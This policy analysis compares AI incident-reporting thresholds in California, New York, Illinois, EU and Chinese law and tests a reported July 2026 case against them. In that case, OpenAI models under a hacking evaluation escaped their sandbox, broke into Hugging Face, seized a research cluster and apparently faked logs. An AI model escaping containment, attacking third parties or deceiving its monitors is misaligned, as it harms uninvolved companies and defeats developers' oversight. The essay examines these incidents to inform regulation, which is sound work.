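A "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does one of three things:

- gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
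- carries out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evades the control of its developer or user.

To meet this definition, a failure must be of a listed kind and cause enough harm. If a model's bad medical advice killed 200 people, the failure would not qualify, because the model would have done none of the three things on the list.

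The law also excludes some risks that would otherwise qualify. One exclusion covers information already publicly available in much the same form, such as a poison recipe in an old textbook. Others cover lawful activity by the federal government, and harm from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage.

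The wording does not make clear how much harm the second category of incident requires. Suppose a terrorist releases a nerve agent with a model's expert help and 30 people die. The developer could argue that no catastrophic risk has materialised, since fewer than 51 people were killed or seriously injured. An official could reply that the release might easily have killed hundreds, and that the 30 deaths are harm resulting from that risk. The developer's reading seems more natural, but the wording does not rule out the official's.

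### Fifteen days and a short statement

A developer must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must also tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

The 24-hour rule applies only to events that are already critical safety incidents, so it does not add a second trigger for reporting before harm occurs. Legislative staff seem to have missed this. California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis written in September, gives the example of a developer that detects that its model helped to develop a bioweapon. An unreleased weapon has not hurt anyone, so the developer would probably have no duty to report it.

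The report itself can be very short. The codified law, as published by Counsel Stack, lists four items:

- the date of the incident
- the reasons it qualifies
- a "short and plain statement" describing it
- whether it involved the developer's internal use of the model.

A developer that learns more later may amend its report but does not have to. The Institute for Law & AI, a legal think tank, calls this "the scantest of information". The EU's Code of Practice provides for much fuller reporting, including regular updates.

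Members of the public can also report incidents through a portal run by the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services. The office must review developers' reports but need not review the public's. The reports are exempt from California's public records law. From January 2027, the office must produce a yearly summary that does not name companies.

### How the line moved

State senator Scott Wiener wrote SB 53 after Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed his more ambitious bill, SB 1047, in 2024. SB 1047 would have required safety measures before training began, including the ability to shut a model down completely, and would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk. It would also have allowed penalties if a model caused harm or posed an imminent risk to public safety. Newsom objected that the bill applied strict standards to large models even when they did basic tasks,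 while smaller models might prove just as dangerous. But he wrote that California could not "afford to wait for a major catastrophe to occur before taking action".

Newsom then asked a group of experts for advice, and Wiener based SB 53 on their report. The committee's July 2025 analysis of SB 53 describes a much broader definition of a critical safety incident than the one that became law.

| Type of incident | July 2025 draft | Enacted law |
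|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to weights | Always reportable | Only if it results in death or bodily injury |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk | Risk of more than 100 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | Risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage |
| Loss of control | If it causes death, bodily injury or financial or property damage | Only if it causes death or bodily injury |
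| Deception of the developer | Reportable unless a test was designed to elicit it | Must also show materially increased catastrophic risk |

Halving the minimum number of victims made the law stricter, but most of the other changes made it more lenient. The July draft covered models that "assist in a cyberattack", so it could apply when a human hacker used a model as a tool. The enacted law covers a cyberattack only if the model conducts it without meaningful human oversight. The draft also counted harm from a "scheme, or course of conduct", whereas the enacted law counts only harm from a single incident.

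The committee's September analysis lists the new harm requirement among several changes made "to address opposition concerns". Other changes removed independent audits and cut the maximum penalty. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) likewise reported that technology industry lobbying had weakened the bill. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025.

### New York and Illinois follow

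New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. At that time, both New York's and California's bills used a threshold of 100 deaths or injuries, or $1 billion in damage (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December with amendments that brought it closer to California's SB 53 (Gluck, 2026, *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*). New York adopted California's definition of catastrophic risk but kept a shorter reporting deadline of 72 hours.

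Illinois followed with SB 315, which Governor J.B. Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 and is the first state law to require independent safety audits of frontier models, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that it has the same exclusions from catastrophic risk as the other two laws. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency agency and Attorney General within 72 hours (Illinois Senate GOP, *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards*, 2026).

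Capitol News Illinois reported that the Illinois law's threshold for property damage is $1 million and that developers must report incidents that "could cause harm". The $1 million figure is probably a mistake for $1 billion. The phrase "could cause harm" makes the law sound far more preventive than the California law it is modelled on, which requires most incidents to be reported only once someone has been harmed.

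Dunne (2026) thinks the three states coordinated their laws, because the laws share their scope, definitions and core duties. With shared definitions, companies don't have to apply three different tests to the same event, but a failure left out of California's definition will probably go unreported in New York and Illinois too.

### Arguments for a high line

The experts who advised Newsom recommended focusing on marginal risk, the danger beyond what people already accept from older technology. A search engine can lead someone to a list of deadly pathogens, but a frontier model might explain how to make a new one. Focusing on marginal risk is a good reason to exclude publicly available information and limit the law to a few kinds of conduct. But it does not explain why someone must be hurt before a developer has to report stolen weights, since the theft of a model that can design pathogens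 is a new danger.

Business groups, including the California Chamber of Commerce, argued that a developer may not know all the facts within 15 days and should not face a large fine for a paperwork error. A harm requirement partly addresses these concerns, because an injury is easier to establish than a risk. But that reasoning fails for stolen weights, because a developer can often tell that someone has copied a file long before it can find out whether the copy led to an injury.

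The drafters could also reply that the state has other sources of information besides incident reports. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from their internal use of frontier models, normally every three months. Safety staff have legal protection if they report a specific and substantial danger, even if it has hurt nobody. These safeguards are useful, but a summary might arrive months after a near miss, and staff who report a danger must be willing to risk their careers.

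In *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a comparison of the three state laws for the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, John Bailey calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can follow. This argument supports modest laws, but not high reporting thresholds. Reporting a near miss doesn't commit a developer to any particular safety measure, and it would help legislators decide which measures are needed.

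### Would the state learn anything new?

Critics can object that the law requires developers to report only incidents that everyone already knows about. If an AI-assisted attack killed more than 50 people, officials would hear about it long before the developer's 15-day reporting deadline.

Investigators might not know that a model was involved. They could spend months tracing the source of a new pathogen while the developer had the terrorist's conversations with its chatbot on file. A report could then be valuable, even if it contained only a few lines of explanation.

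The critics have a stronger case when they say that the information comes too late. According to SB 53's own findings, reporting should help the government respond if models develop capabilities that "may pose a threat to the public", but most of the law's triggers apply only after a threat has led to harm. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report by Singer and colleagues, describes SB 53 as a way to generate evidence for future policy, and says California still needs to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. Wiener himself now calls it a mistake that the law did not cover OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*).

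The critics have the better argument about stolen weights, but some filter was reasonable for the July draft's deception category. That category had no minimum severity, so it might have covered a coding model that falsely told its engineers it had bypassed a monitoring check only once. A legislator could require a report whenever a developer confirms that someone has copied its model's weights, whether or not anyone is hurt. The EU's Code of Practice already asks companies to report stolen weights. Such thefts should be rare enough that the reports would not overwhelm anyone.

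### Proposals to change the definition

From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must review SB 53's definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", which determine who has to report, and recommend updates every year. Nobody has a similar duty to review the definition of "critical safety incident", which determines what developers must report.

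The legislature may do so anyway. On 7 December 2026 Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chaired the committee that analysed SB 53, introduced AB 1, a bill to revise the law. According to *RTFB* (Mowshowitz, 2026), AB 1 would treat recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop better AI systems, as a catastrophic risk and lower the computing threshold to 10^25 operations. The second and fourth categories of incident depend on the definition of catastrophic risk, so broadening it could make more incidents reportable. The lower threshold would extend the law to models trained with a tenth as much computing power. Mowshowitz supports the bill but expects it to need technical corrections.

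The FRONTIER Act, proposed in Congress, would require incident reports from every developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations, according to *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*. A federal reporting law could in effect replace California's reporting rules, because SB 53 lets the Office of Emergency Services accept compliance with the federal law instead if its requirements are at least roughly as strict.

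A federal law would still need a usable definition. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a comment that the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, wrote on a proposed federal framework, warns that the term "critical safety incident" could cause the same trouble as a 2022 law on reporting cyberattacks against critical infrastructure. Four years after Congress passed that law, it still had no settled definition of a reportable incident.

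### Failures A to C under SB 53

SB 53 would not apply to most triage systems, hiring tools or payment assistants, because few of them are frontier models. Even if the three invented systems all ran on frontier models, the developers of those models would probably have nothing to report.

Failure A, the triage error that leads to one patient's death, is far below the minimum for a catastrophic risk. The death would count as a critical safety incident if it resulted from a loss of control, but a system that ranks a patient wrongly is still performing its assigned task, though badly. The EU's rules, once they apply, would make the same death reportable.

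Failure B, the hiring tool that wrongly rejects 40,000 applicants from one ethnic group, causes no death, injury or property damage, so it would not be reportable even if the tool had rejected four million people.

Failure C, the five-hour payment outage, costs customers 120,000 euros before refunds, far below the $1 billion threshold. Even a larger loss would not make it a critical safety incident, because an outage is not a cyberattack, a theft or an escape from control. If the payment assistant had stolen the money on its own initiative, its conduct would be on the list, but the theft would qualify only if it exceeded $1 billion. Failure D, the break-in by a model under test, is closer to what the drafters had in mind because an unsupervised cyberattack is on the list, but the break-in hurt nobody.

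## The July 2026 OpenAI breach of Hugging Face, tested against these laws

Something like Failure D, the hypothetical break-in by a model under test, happened in July 2026. OpenAI models taking a test of hacking ability left their test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. No human had directed them to.

The public learned about this event and similar ones in stages:

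- On 16 July, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) described an intrusion by an autonomous AI agent. The company did not yet know whose model was behind it.
- On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its own models were responsible. They were GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype.
- On 30 July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that a Claude model had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations.
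- On 5 August, Meta disclosed that its Muse Spark 1.1 model had hacked an outside organisation, according to a letter from the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026).

The harm to Hugging Face was limited. OpenAI's models reached some internal datasets and several credentials, but Hugging Face found no tampering with its public models and datasets. It rebuilt the affected machines, replaced the credentials and told the police. OpenAI later found that its models had also used four accounts on four other services during the incident.

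### Did the models deceive OpenAI?

California's SB 53 has four categories of critical safety incident. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) rules out the three that require harm, since nobody died or was injured and the damage was far below $1 billion. The fourth requires that the model deceived its developer to get round controls or monitoring, that it did so outside an evaluation designed to elicit that behaviour, and that its conduct shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

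A model can bypass a control without deceiving anyone, just as a burglar can by breaking a lock. Arnold and Llerena thought the models might have deceived OpenAI, because they bypassed its restrictions and tried to pass the test with stolen answers. But they also saw a more innocent reading, that the models simply used every available means to solve a task. When Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, nobody outside the companies knew whether the models had tried to hide what they were doing.

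In late August, the AI research organisations METR and Redwood Research published an investigation that OpenAI had allowed them to carry out. Mission Local, a San Francisco news outlet, reports that the AI agents had faked parts of their activity logs. Tech Policy Press' *August 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) lists a Reuters story whose headline describes agents that "tried to cover tracks". If OpenAI relied on those logs to monitor its models, faking them is close to what the fourth category describes.

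Drawing on a conference talk by OpenAI staff, however, Küsters writes in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that concealment was not the main problem, and that some agents seem to have recognised in their written reasoning that their actions were illegitimate. Both accounts could be right, because about 700 agents joined the attack and did not all behave alike. SB 53 refers to a model that "uses deceptive techniques" and does not require most copies to do so, so a few dishonest agents might be enough to meet that wording.

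Anthropic and Meta have a better argument than OpenAI on this element. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) attributes their incidents to configuration errors that gave the models internet access. A model that uses a connection left open by mistake has not clearly subverted any control.

### Does a hacking test count as an exclusion?

KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reported that SB 53 expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. This overstates the exclusion, which covers only an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", where the behaviour is deceiving the developer to get round its controls.

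OpenAI designed its test to measure how well models could hack targets inside a closed environment. The test encouraged models to hack those targets, but not other systems. As far as Arnold and Llerena know, OpenAI did not plan for an attack on a real company.

OpenAI could reply that it invited this sort of behaviour by deliberately switching off safeguards that normally stop its models from hacking. But it invited attacks only on the test's own targets. If the first element is met, the second probably is too.

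### Did the breach show a greater risk of catastrophe?

Arnold and Llerena consider the third element the hardest to satisfy. Autonomous hacking makes a model's actions more consequential, but so do most improvements in AI. An event with little financial damage and no injuries is also far less severe than the mass harm in SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk.

However, the third element is about risk, so the small amount of damage in July does not determine whether it is met. The definition also lists cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight and evading the developer's control, both of which resemble the breach. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls the event a "warning shot" and accepts that current models could cause loss-of-control incidents. That admission would make it harder for the company to argue that the breach showed no increase in risk,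 though losing control of a model need not threaten mass harm.

OpenAI also has evidence in its favor. After the incident, it measured how often a model tried to compromise infrastructure during the same test, and found that the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the software and instructions used in ChatGPT. This suggests that the breach is weak evidence about the risk from products in public use. But SB 53, in the text archived by AGORA, also counts risks from a developer's "development, storage, use" of a model, so danger from research inside the company is relevant.

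Some of the facts needed to judge the risk are still missing. Arnold and Llerena wanted to know how secure the test environment was, what pressures the task put on the models, and how quickly OpenAI noticed and stopped them. OpenAI has since answered part of this. An internal team saw a model get forbidden internet access in late May, and the alert that led to the investigation came on 19 July. But METR and Redwood examined only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, and agreed not to investigate how effective OpenAI's safeguards were or how well it responded.

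The evidence now public probably satisfies the first two elements, and the third could go either way. Arnold and Llerena's best objection is that officials need reports to find out whether an incident shows a greater risk, but SB 53 requires a developer to report only if the incident does show one. A developer that is unsure therefore has a reason to stay silent, and officials cannot check the developer's judgment without a report.

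### California's answer

The California Governor's Office of Emergency Services receives the reports. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director there, told a state Assembly hearing on 10 August that the breach "did not meet the threshold" for one. A spokesperson later told Mission Local that the law is not meant to make AI companies report all their cybersecurity incidents. OpenAI and Anthropic were also on the hearing's agenda, according to the California Assembly's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026).

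The spokesperson is right about the law, but this is a weak defence of the result. If a criminal tricks an OpenAI employee into revealing a password, the state can reasonably leave it to ordinary cybersecurity rules. An attack by a developer's own model on an uninvolved company is much rarer and reveals more about AI. Snow also spoke 16 days before OpenAI and the outside investigators published their main findings, so he may not have known about the faked logs.

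The office may not make the final decision. Only the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, can sue for penalties under SB 53, and he has announced an investigation into the breach. If he decided that the fourth category applied, a court might have to interpret it for the first time. *US states' scrutiny of OpenAI follows mounting concerns over Hugging Face hack* (Whitford, 2026) reports a separate inquiry by 15 Republican attorneys general.

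If OpenAI did have to report the breach, the timing would also be a problem. OpenAI linked its models to the breach on 20 July, so a 15-day deadline counted from then would have expired on 4 August, before the hearing and well before the fuller reports. The company knew far more than the public at that time, and its own records, not what journalists knew, would determine when it had discovered a critical safety incident.

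### The harms listed in the EU's AI Act

The breach is a poor fit for the EU's list of serious harms. Nobody died or became ill, and there is no sign of environmental damage. Even if a court considered Hugging Face critical infrastructure, the company could rebuild its machines, so the disruption was not irreversible. Serious harm to property would be hard to show for the same reason.

An infringement of fundamental rights is the most likely candidate. OpenAI says the agents obtained "limited private data", and in July Hugging Face was still checking whether they had reached partner or customer data. If the data included information about identifiable people, the breach might have infringed their right to data protection. But under the European Commission's draft guidance on high-risk systems, only significant, large-scale interference counts, so a small leak would not qualify if the Commission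 applied the same standard here.

The Code of Practice's deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches applies even without these harms, but only if the Act applies to the test.

### Research before release

Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development on an AI model before it is placed on the market or put into service. Küsters thinks the exemption probably covers the breach, since the model mainly responsible was unreleased and OpenAI was testing it internally. He adds that the duty to report serious incidents under Article 55(1)(c) applies to providers of models already on the market. He concludes that there was no clear channel for reporting the breach to the AI Office.

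His argument is strongest for the prototype, which OpenAI never intended to release, and weaker for GPT-5.6 Sol. In its first account, OpenAI distinguishes Sol from the "pre-release" model, which suggests that Sol was already available. Sol played a smaller part, but its agents copied some private data from Hugging Face into a public dataset. If Sol was on the market, OpenAI already had duties as its provider, and a lawyer could argue that an internal test did not suspend them.

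Article 2(8) also has an exception for testing in real-world conditions. In the Act, this phrase refers to trials that a company plans to run outside the laboratory. Although the models reached the real world, their escape is hard to describe as a planned trial because OpenAI tried to prevent it.

The Commission may rely on a different theory. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. Article 55 gives this theory some support, because it requires providers to assess and reduce risks from a model's development as well as its use. A company with models on the market could therefore be at fault for ignoring how dangerous its tests had become. Some lawyers doubt that the Act covers the breaches, since they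 happened during testing.

If the Commission is right, OpenAI could be fined over an event it had no duty to report. That would be strange for a law meant to alert authorities early, but it is possible because the duty to assess risk does not depend on the harms listed in Article 3(49).

### Where the EU inquiries stand

*EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reported in October that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. Both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests for information (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, said the requests covered security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of how models are used.

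By 6 December the Commission was still assessing the replies. Stanciuc reports that Bloomberg's sources expected formal proceedings in December or January. The Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales. OpenAI might object that the AI Office gained its enforcement powers only on 2 August, after the breach. However, the duties had already applied for a year by then.

### Would SB 1047 have covered it?

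Scott Wiener, the state senator behind both Californian bills, told Mission Local that he believed SB 1047 would have covered the breach if Governor Gavin Newsom had not vetoed it. The bill's text, archived as AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), supports his view well but not conclusively.

SB 1047 would have required developers to report an "artificial intelligence safety incident" to the attorney general. Such incidents included a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user" and a critical failure of technical or administrative controls. The breach fits both descriptions, neither of which required deception or harm. The reporting duty had no exclusion for evaluations, although some of the bill's other duties did.

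But the incident also had to be one that "demonstrably increases the risk of a critical harm". Critical harms included mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. They also included similar losses from criminal conduct by a model with limited human oversight. OpenAI could have argued, much as under SB 53, that a breach with so little damage did not show a greater risk of catastrophe.

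The wording of SB 1047 is still somewhat easier to satisfy, because "demonstrably" concerns whether the increase in risk can be proved, while "materially" in SB 53 concerns its size. A small increase that investigators could prove might have met the vetoed bill's threshold. The developer would also have had to report within 72 hours of learning facts that supported a reasonable belief that an incident had occurred, so it could not have waited until it was certain.

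A report on the breach itself would have added little warning, because OpenAI made the connection on 20 July and told the public the next day, within the 72-hour limit. The bill might have been more useful in May, when an OpenAI team saw the forbidden internet access. If that access counted as a critical failure of controls and also raised the risk of a critical harm, the attorney general would have heard about it roughly six weeks before the models entered Hugging Face. Proving the increased risk might still have been hard then, although AI agents linked to OpenAI also hijacked a German website in May, according to a Reuters report cited by Mission Local.

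### OpenAI's request and Newsom's order

On 21 August OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law the company had not supported until after Newsom signed it. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, OpenAI wants developers to monitor models for potential serious incidents during training and evaluation. It would define such incidents as conduct that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information.

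This definition would cover the Hugging Face breach without any argument about deception or catastrophe. The word "could" means a developer would not have to wait for confirmed harm. But the definition covers only third parties, so it would leave out a model that broke into its own developer's systems. OpenAI's models did that too, and gained full control of one of the company's research clusters.

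SB 53 already applies to models that a developer uses only internally, but the emergency office reads the law's definition of an incident as excluding this breach. If legislators added a duty to monitor, they would also have to make such incidents reportable for the state to learn of them.

Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, quotes Darren Kimura, the head of an AI control company, who warns that such rules could protect large companies from competition. OpenAI says its new safeguards have been expensive. Kimura's objection has some force against constant monitoring, which takes staff and computing power, but very little against requiring developers to report attacks they have already confirmed.

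Newsom's office initially defended SB 53 as a law designed to be updated as threats change. In September he ordered state agencies to develop new AI safety plans, reviving parts of the bill he had vetoed, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). The order didn't change SB 53's threshold, because an order to agencies can't rewrite a definition in a statute. Legislators could change the threshold through AB 1, a bill introduced in December to revise the law.

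### Character, gravity and scale

The best reason to require a report is that software got past the barriers its developer had built to contain it and attacked a company that had no part in the test. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, an AI safety group, told KQED that if a foreign state had deliberately done the same, people would probably call it "a dangerous act of cyber-espionage". OpenAI did not intend the attack, which matters for blame, but the authorities would have wanted to know about it either way.

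The breach's gravity was low if only actual consequences count. Hugging Face lost control of some data and credentials and had to spend time on repairs. The potential consequences were much worse, because the agents had administrator-level access to several of the company's clusters. Hugging Face checked the software it distributes and found no tampering, but many developers build products from files it hosts, so tampering could have harmed people with no connection to the test.

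Hugging Face recorded more than 17,000 actions by the intruders, but that number mostly reflects how fast AI agents work. The main intrusion lasted only days, and the known victims were one company and the holders of a few accounts. For a reporting threshold based on scale, the number of people and systems affected is a better measure than the number of actions. By that measure, the breach was smaller than failure C, the payment outage that affected 60,000 customers.

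## Numerical thresholds for scale

Financial regulators already count the people and systems that a failure affects. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), an EU law that took effect in January 2025, requires banks, insurers and other financial firms to report "major" failures of their computer systems. DORA defines a major incident loosely, as one with a "high adverse impact" on the systems behind a firm's critical or important functions. The European Commission's supplementary regulation, *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1772* (2024), sets the numerical thresholds.

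### What makes an incident "major"

An incident can be major only if it affects a critical service. This condition is easy to meet, because any financial service that needs a licence or that an authority supervises counts as critical. The firm then compares the incident with six thresholds.

| Criterion | The incident crosses the threshold if any of these is true |
|---|---|
| Clients, counterparts and transactions | It affects more than 10% of the service's clients, more than 100,000 clients, more than 30% of the financial firms involved, more than 10% of an average day's transactions (by number or value), or a client or firm of special importance |
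| Duration and downtime | It lasts more than 24 hours, or a service that supports a critical function is down for more than 2 hours |
| Geographical spread | It has an impact in two or more member states |
| Data losses | It compromises data in a way that harms the firm's business objectives or its ability to meet regulatory requirements |
| Economic impact | It costs the firm more than 100,000 euros, or probably will |
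| Reputation | The media cover it, different clients complain repeatedly, or the firm is likely to miss regulatory requirements or lose important business |

An incident that affects a critical service is major if it crosses two of the six thresholds. Conditions in the same row count as one threshold, so an outage that affects 12% of clients and 15% of transactions has crossed only one.

Under DORA, a successful, malicious break-in that may lead to data losses is a major incident by itself, even if no client notices it. The Commission explains that intrusions can have serious consequences that nobody sees at first, yet may not meet many of the other criteria. DORA therefore classifies outages by their scale and break-ins by their nature. If the model in failure D (the break-in during a test) had entered a bank's server, the bank might have had to report the break-in even though it caused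 no lasting damage. A lawyer could dispute whether a break-in is "malicious" when no human ordered it, but the bank would probably not know that no human had ordered it when it had to decide whether to report.

### Failure C becomes reportable

Failure C is the five-hour outage of a bank's payment assistant. Payment services need a licence, so the outage affects a critical service. It also crosses three thresholds:

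- It affects 60,000 of the bank's 500,000 customers. That is 12%, above the limit of 10%, although 60,000 is below the alternative limit of 100,000.
- It lasts five hours, well over the two-hour limit on downtime, if the assistant supports a critical function.
- It costs the bank 120,000 euros in refunds, and the regulation counts compensation to customers as a cost.

The other two thresholds are enough without the last item, which the bank could dispute because returning money it should never have taken is arguably not a loss.

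The bank must send a first notification within four hours of classifying the incident as major, and no later than 24 hours after becoming aware of it. It must send a fuller report within 72 hours of that notification, and a final report within a month of the fuller one. Under the EU's AI Act, by comparison, a provider has ten days to report a death.

The same outage is far below the figures for catastrophic harm in California's SB 53. DORA is meant to alert financial supervisors to ordinary outages before they spread to other firms, while SB 53 is about catastrophes. But many serious failures fall between the two. Gomez and colleagues give the example of a cyber breach that causes documented psychological harm to 10,000 users but falls below California's figures for casualties and damage. They prefer DORA's figures, which they consider measurable, graduated and realistic. When they list those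 figures, they leave out the rule that an incident must cross two thresholds. This matters because a cost of 100,000 euros alone would be a very low threshold for a large bank.

### The first year of DORA reports

Financial firms in the EU reported 3,383 major incidents for 2025, according to the first official count, the European Supervisory Authorities' *2025 Report on major ICT-related incidents* (2026). That is an average of 282 a month, or 0.18 per firm over the year. At that rate, the average firm would report about once every five or six years, though banks reported more often.

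The count is only a rough guide to the number of separate events. It leaves out about 15% of the incidents that firms notified, because their final reports had not arrived by February 2026. It also counts some events many times, since each affected firm reports separately. A fault in the euro area's payment system in February and a blackout in Spain and Portugal in April both produced visible peaks.

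Most of the incidents did little measurable harm. Almost 60% affected fewer than 1,000 clients or none at all. In about half, the firm reported a cost of zero or below 1,000 euros, and in another 15% it left the cost field blank. The authorities suggest this may be because firms detected and contained the problems quickly. AFME, a lobby group for large banks, instead argues that the thresholds are "only loosely aligned with actual impact" and that large institutions can reach them quickly.

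Both explanations could be true, but AFME's fits the rules better. For example, if an internal system that a bank shares with a foreign branch supports a critical function and fails for three hours at night, the failure crosses the thresholds for downtime and geographical spread. The bank then has to report it even if no customer noticed. Downtime was one of the two criteria that firms met most often.

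However, a report can be worthwhile even when few clients are affected. A payment company with 3,000 clients crosses the 10% threshold when an incident affects 301 of them, as the drafters intended. The cost figures are also unreliable. The authorities think some firms wrongly left out the time their own staff spent on the incident.

The number of reports seems manageable for authorities across Europe, though it is higher than before. Germany's supervisor, BaFin, received notably more reports than under the earlier payment services rules, according to Mondaq's *BaFin publishes its 2026 Risks in Focus*, but DORA also covers more kinds of firm.

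### Cloud services and online platforms

NIS2, the EU's general cybersecurity directive, requires the companies it covers to report "significant" incidents. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2690* (2024) defines that term for cloud services, data centres, online marketplaces, search engines, social networks and a few others. An incident needs to meet only one of the regulation's criteria to count as significant.

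The financial threshold is a direct loss of 500,000 euros or 5% of the company's turnover in the previous year, whichever is lower. A company with a turnover of 2 million euros must report a loss above 100,000 euros. The 500,000 euro limit applies to any company with a turnover of more than 10 million euros.

The thresholds for outages depend on the service and exclude planned maintenance. A cloud provider must report if its service is completely unavailable for more than 30 minutes. It must also report a partial outage of more than an hour that affects over 5% of its EU users or over 1 million of them, whichever number is smaller. Marketplaces, search engines and social networks have the same user thresholds but no minimum duration, so the rule, read literally, covers a one-minute outage that affects enough users.

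NIS2 goes further than DORA on near misses. Its financial threshold applies to an incident that has caused the loss or "is capable of causing" it. The same wording applies to death, and a single death is enough. If a cloud fault cut off an ambulance service for ten minutes and nobody happened to need an ambulance, the provider would probably still have to report it.

A legislator could attach the same words to the numerical thresholds in an AI law. The law would then cover dangerous events that happened to end well, but it would be less certain whether an event met a threshold, because a company can count its actual losses more easily than the losses it might have had.

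### Crashes of automated vehicles

NHTSA, the American road-safety regulator, has collected crash reports since 2021 and has had time to adjust its thresholds. Its current order, the *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), covers automated driving systems, which do all the driving under at least some conditions, and Level 2 driver assistance, which can steer and brake but requires the driver to pay attention throughout. Either counts as in use if it was on at any time in the 30 seconds before the crash.

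The most serious crashes have no numerical threshold. A company must report a crash within five days if it kills anyone, sends anyone to hospital, sets off an air bag or involves a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user. For automated driving systems, the company must also report a crash within five days if any vehicle needs towing.

The amended order sets a dollar threshold only for lesser crashes involving automated driving systems, which companies report monthly. A company must report such a crash if it expects the property damage to exceed $1,000. Below that amount, it must still report if the automated vehicle was the only one in the crash or if it struck another vehicle or object. The exemption therefore mostly covers crashes in which someone else hit the automated vehicle. The low threshold works well because these crashes are also the least likely to reveal a software fault.

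The 2025 amendment relaxed other requirements too. NHTSA dropped the one-day deadline for the worst crashes and stopped requiring reports of Level 2 crashes that were reportable only because a vehicle was towed. Companies no longer have to file monthly reports confirming that they had no crashes, and two companies no longer have to report the same crash unless they have different information.

NHTSA's notice *Agency Information Collection Activities* (May 2026) estimates that companies will spend 19,208 hours a year on reports under the amended order, down from 31,319 in the previous estimate. NHTSA cut several kinds of paperwork at once, so the $1,000 threshold cannot explain the whole reduction. The agency expects 3,704 Level 2 reports a year, consistent with what it has received under the new rules, and 5,425 reports on automated driving systems. Nearly half of the latter will still be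 monthly reports of less serious crashes.

NHTSA defends the change on the basis of thousands of reports, from which it concluded that "fender bender" crashes were less likely to give it anything to act on. It also refused to require reports of near misses because this would increase the burden on companies. Consumer Reports' *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program* objected that the amendment dropped some useful reporting and did little about companies that fail to report. Starting with a low threshold and raising it once NHTSA knew which reports were useful is sensible for a new technology, but the agency will find it harder to notice if the crashes companies no longer have to report become more common or more informative.

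### China's four grades

Under measures in force since 1 November 2025, China grades cybersecurity incidents as general, significant, major or particularly major. The definition of an incident covers software faults as well as attacks. An incident falls into a grade if it reaches any one of that grade's thresholds. *China's New Cyber Incident Reporting Rules* (Yang, 2025) sets out the figures, some of which appear below.

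| Type of impact | Significant | Major | Particularly major |
|---|---|---|---|
| People whose personal data leaked | 1 million | 10 million | 100 million |
| People whose transport or utilities failed | 100,000 | 1 million | 10 million |
| Complete failure of critical infrastructure | 10 minutes | 1 hour | 6 hours |
| Loss of critical infrastructure's main function | 30 minutes | 3 hours | 24 hours |
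| Direct economic loss | 5 million yuan | 20 million yuan | 100 million yuan |

The first report is due very quickly. Operators of critical infrastructure have one hour, state bodies have two and everyone else has four.

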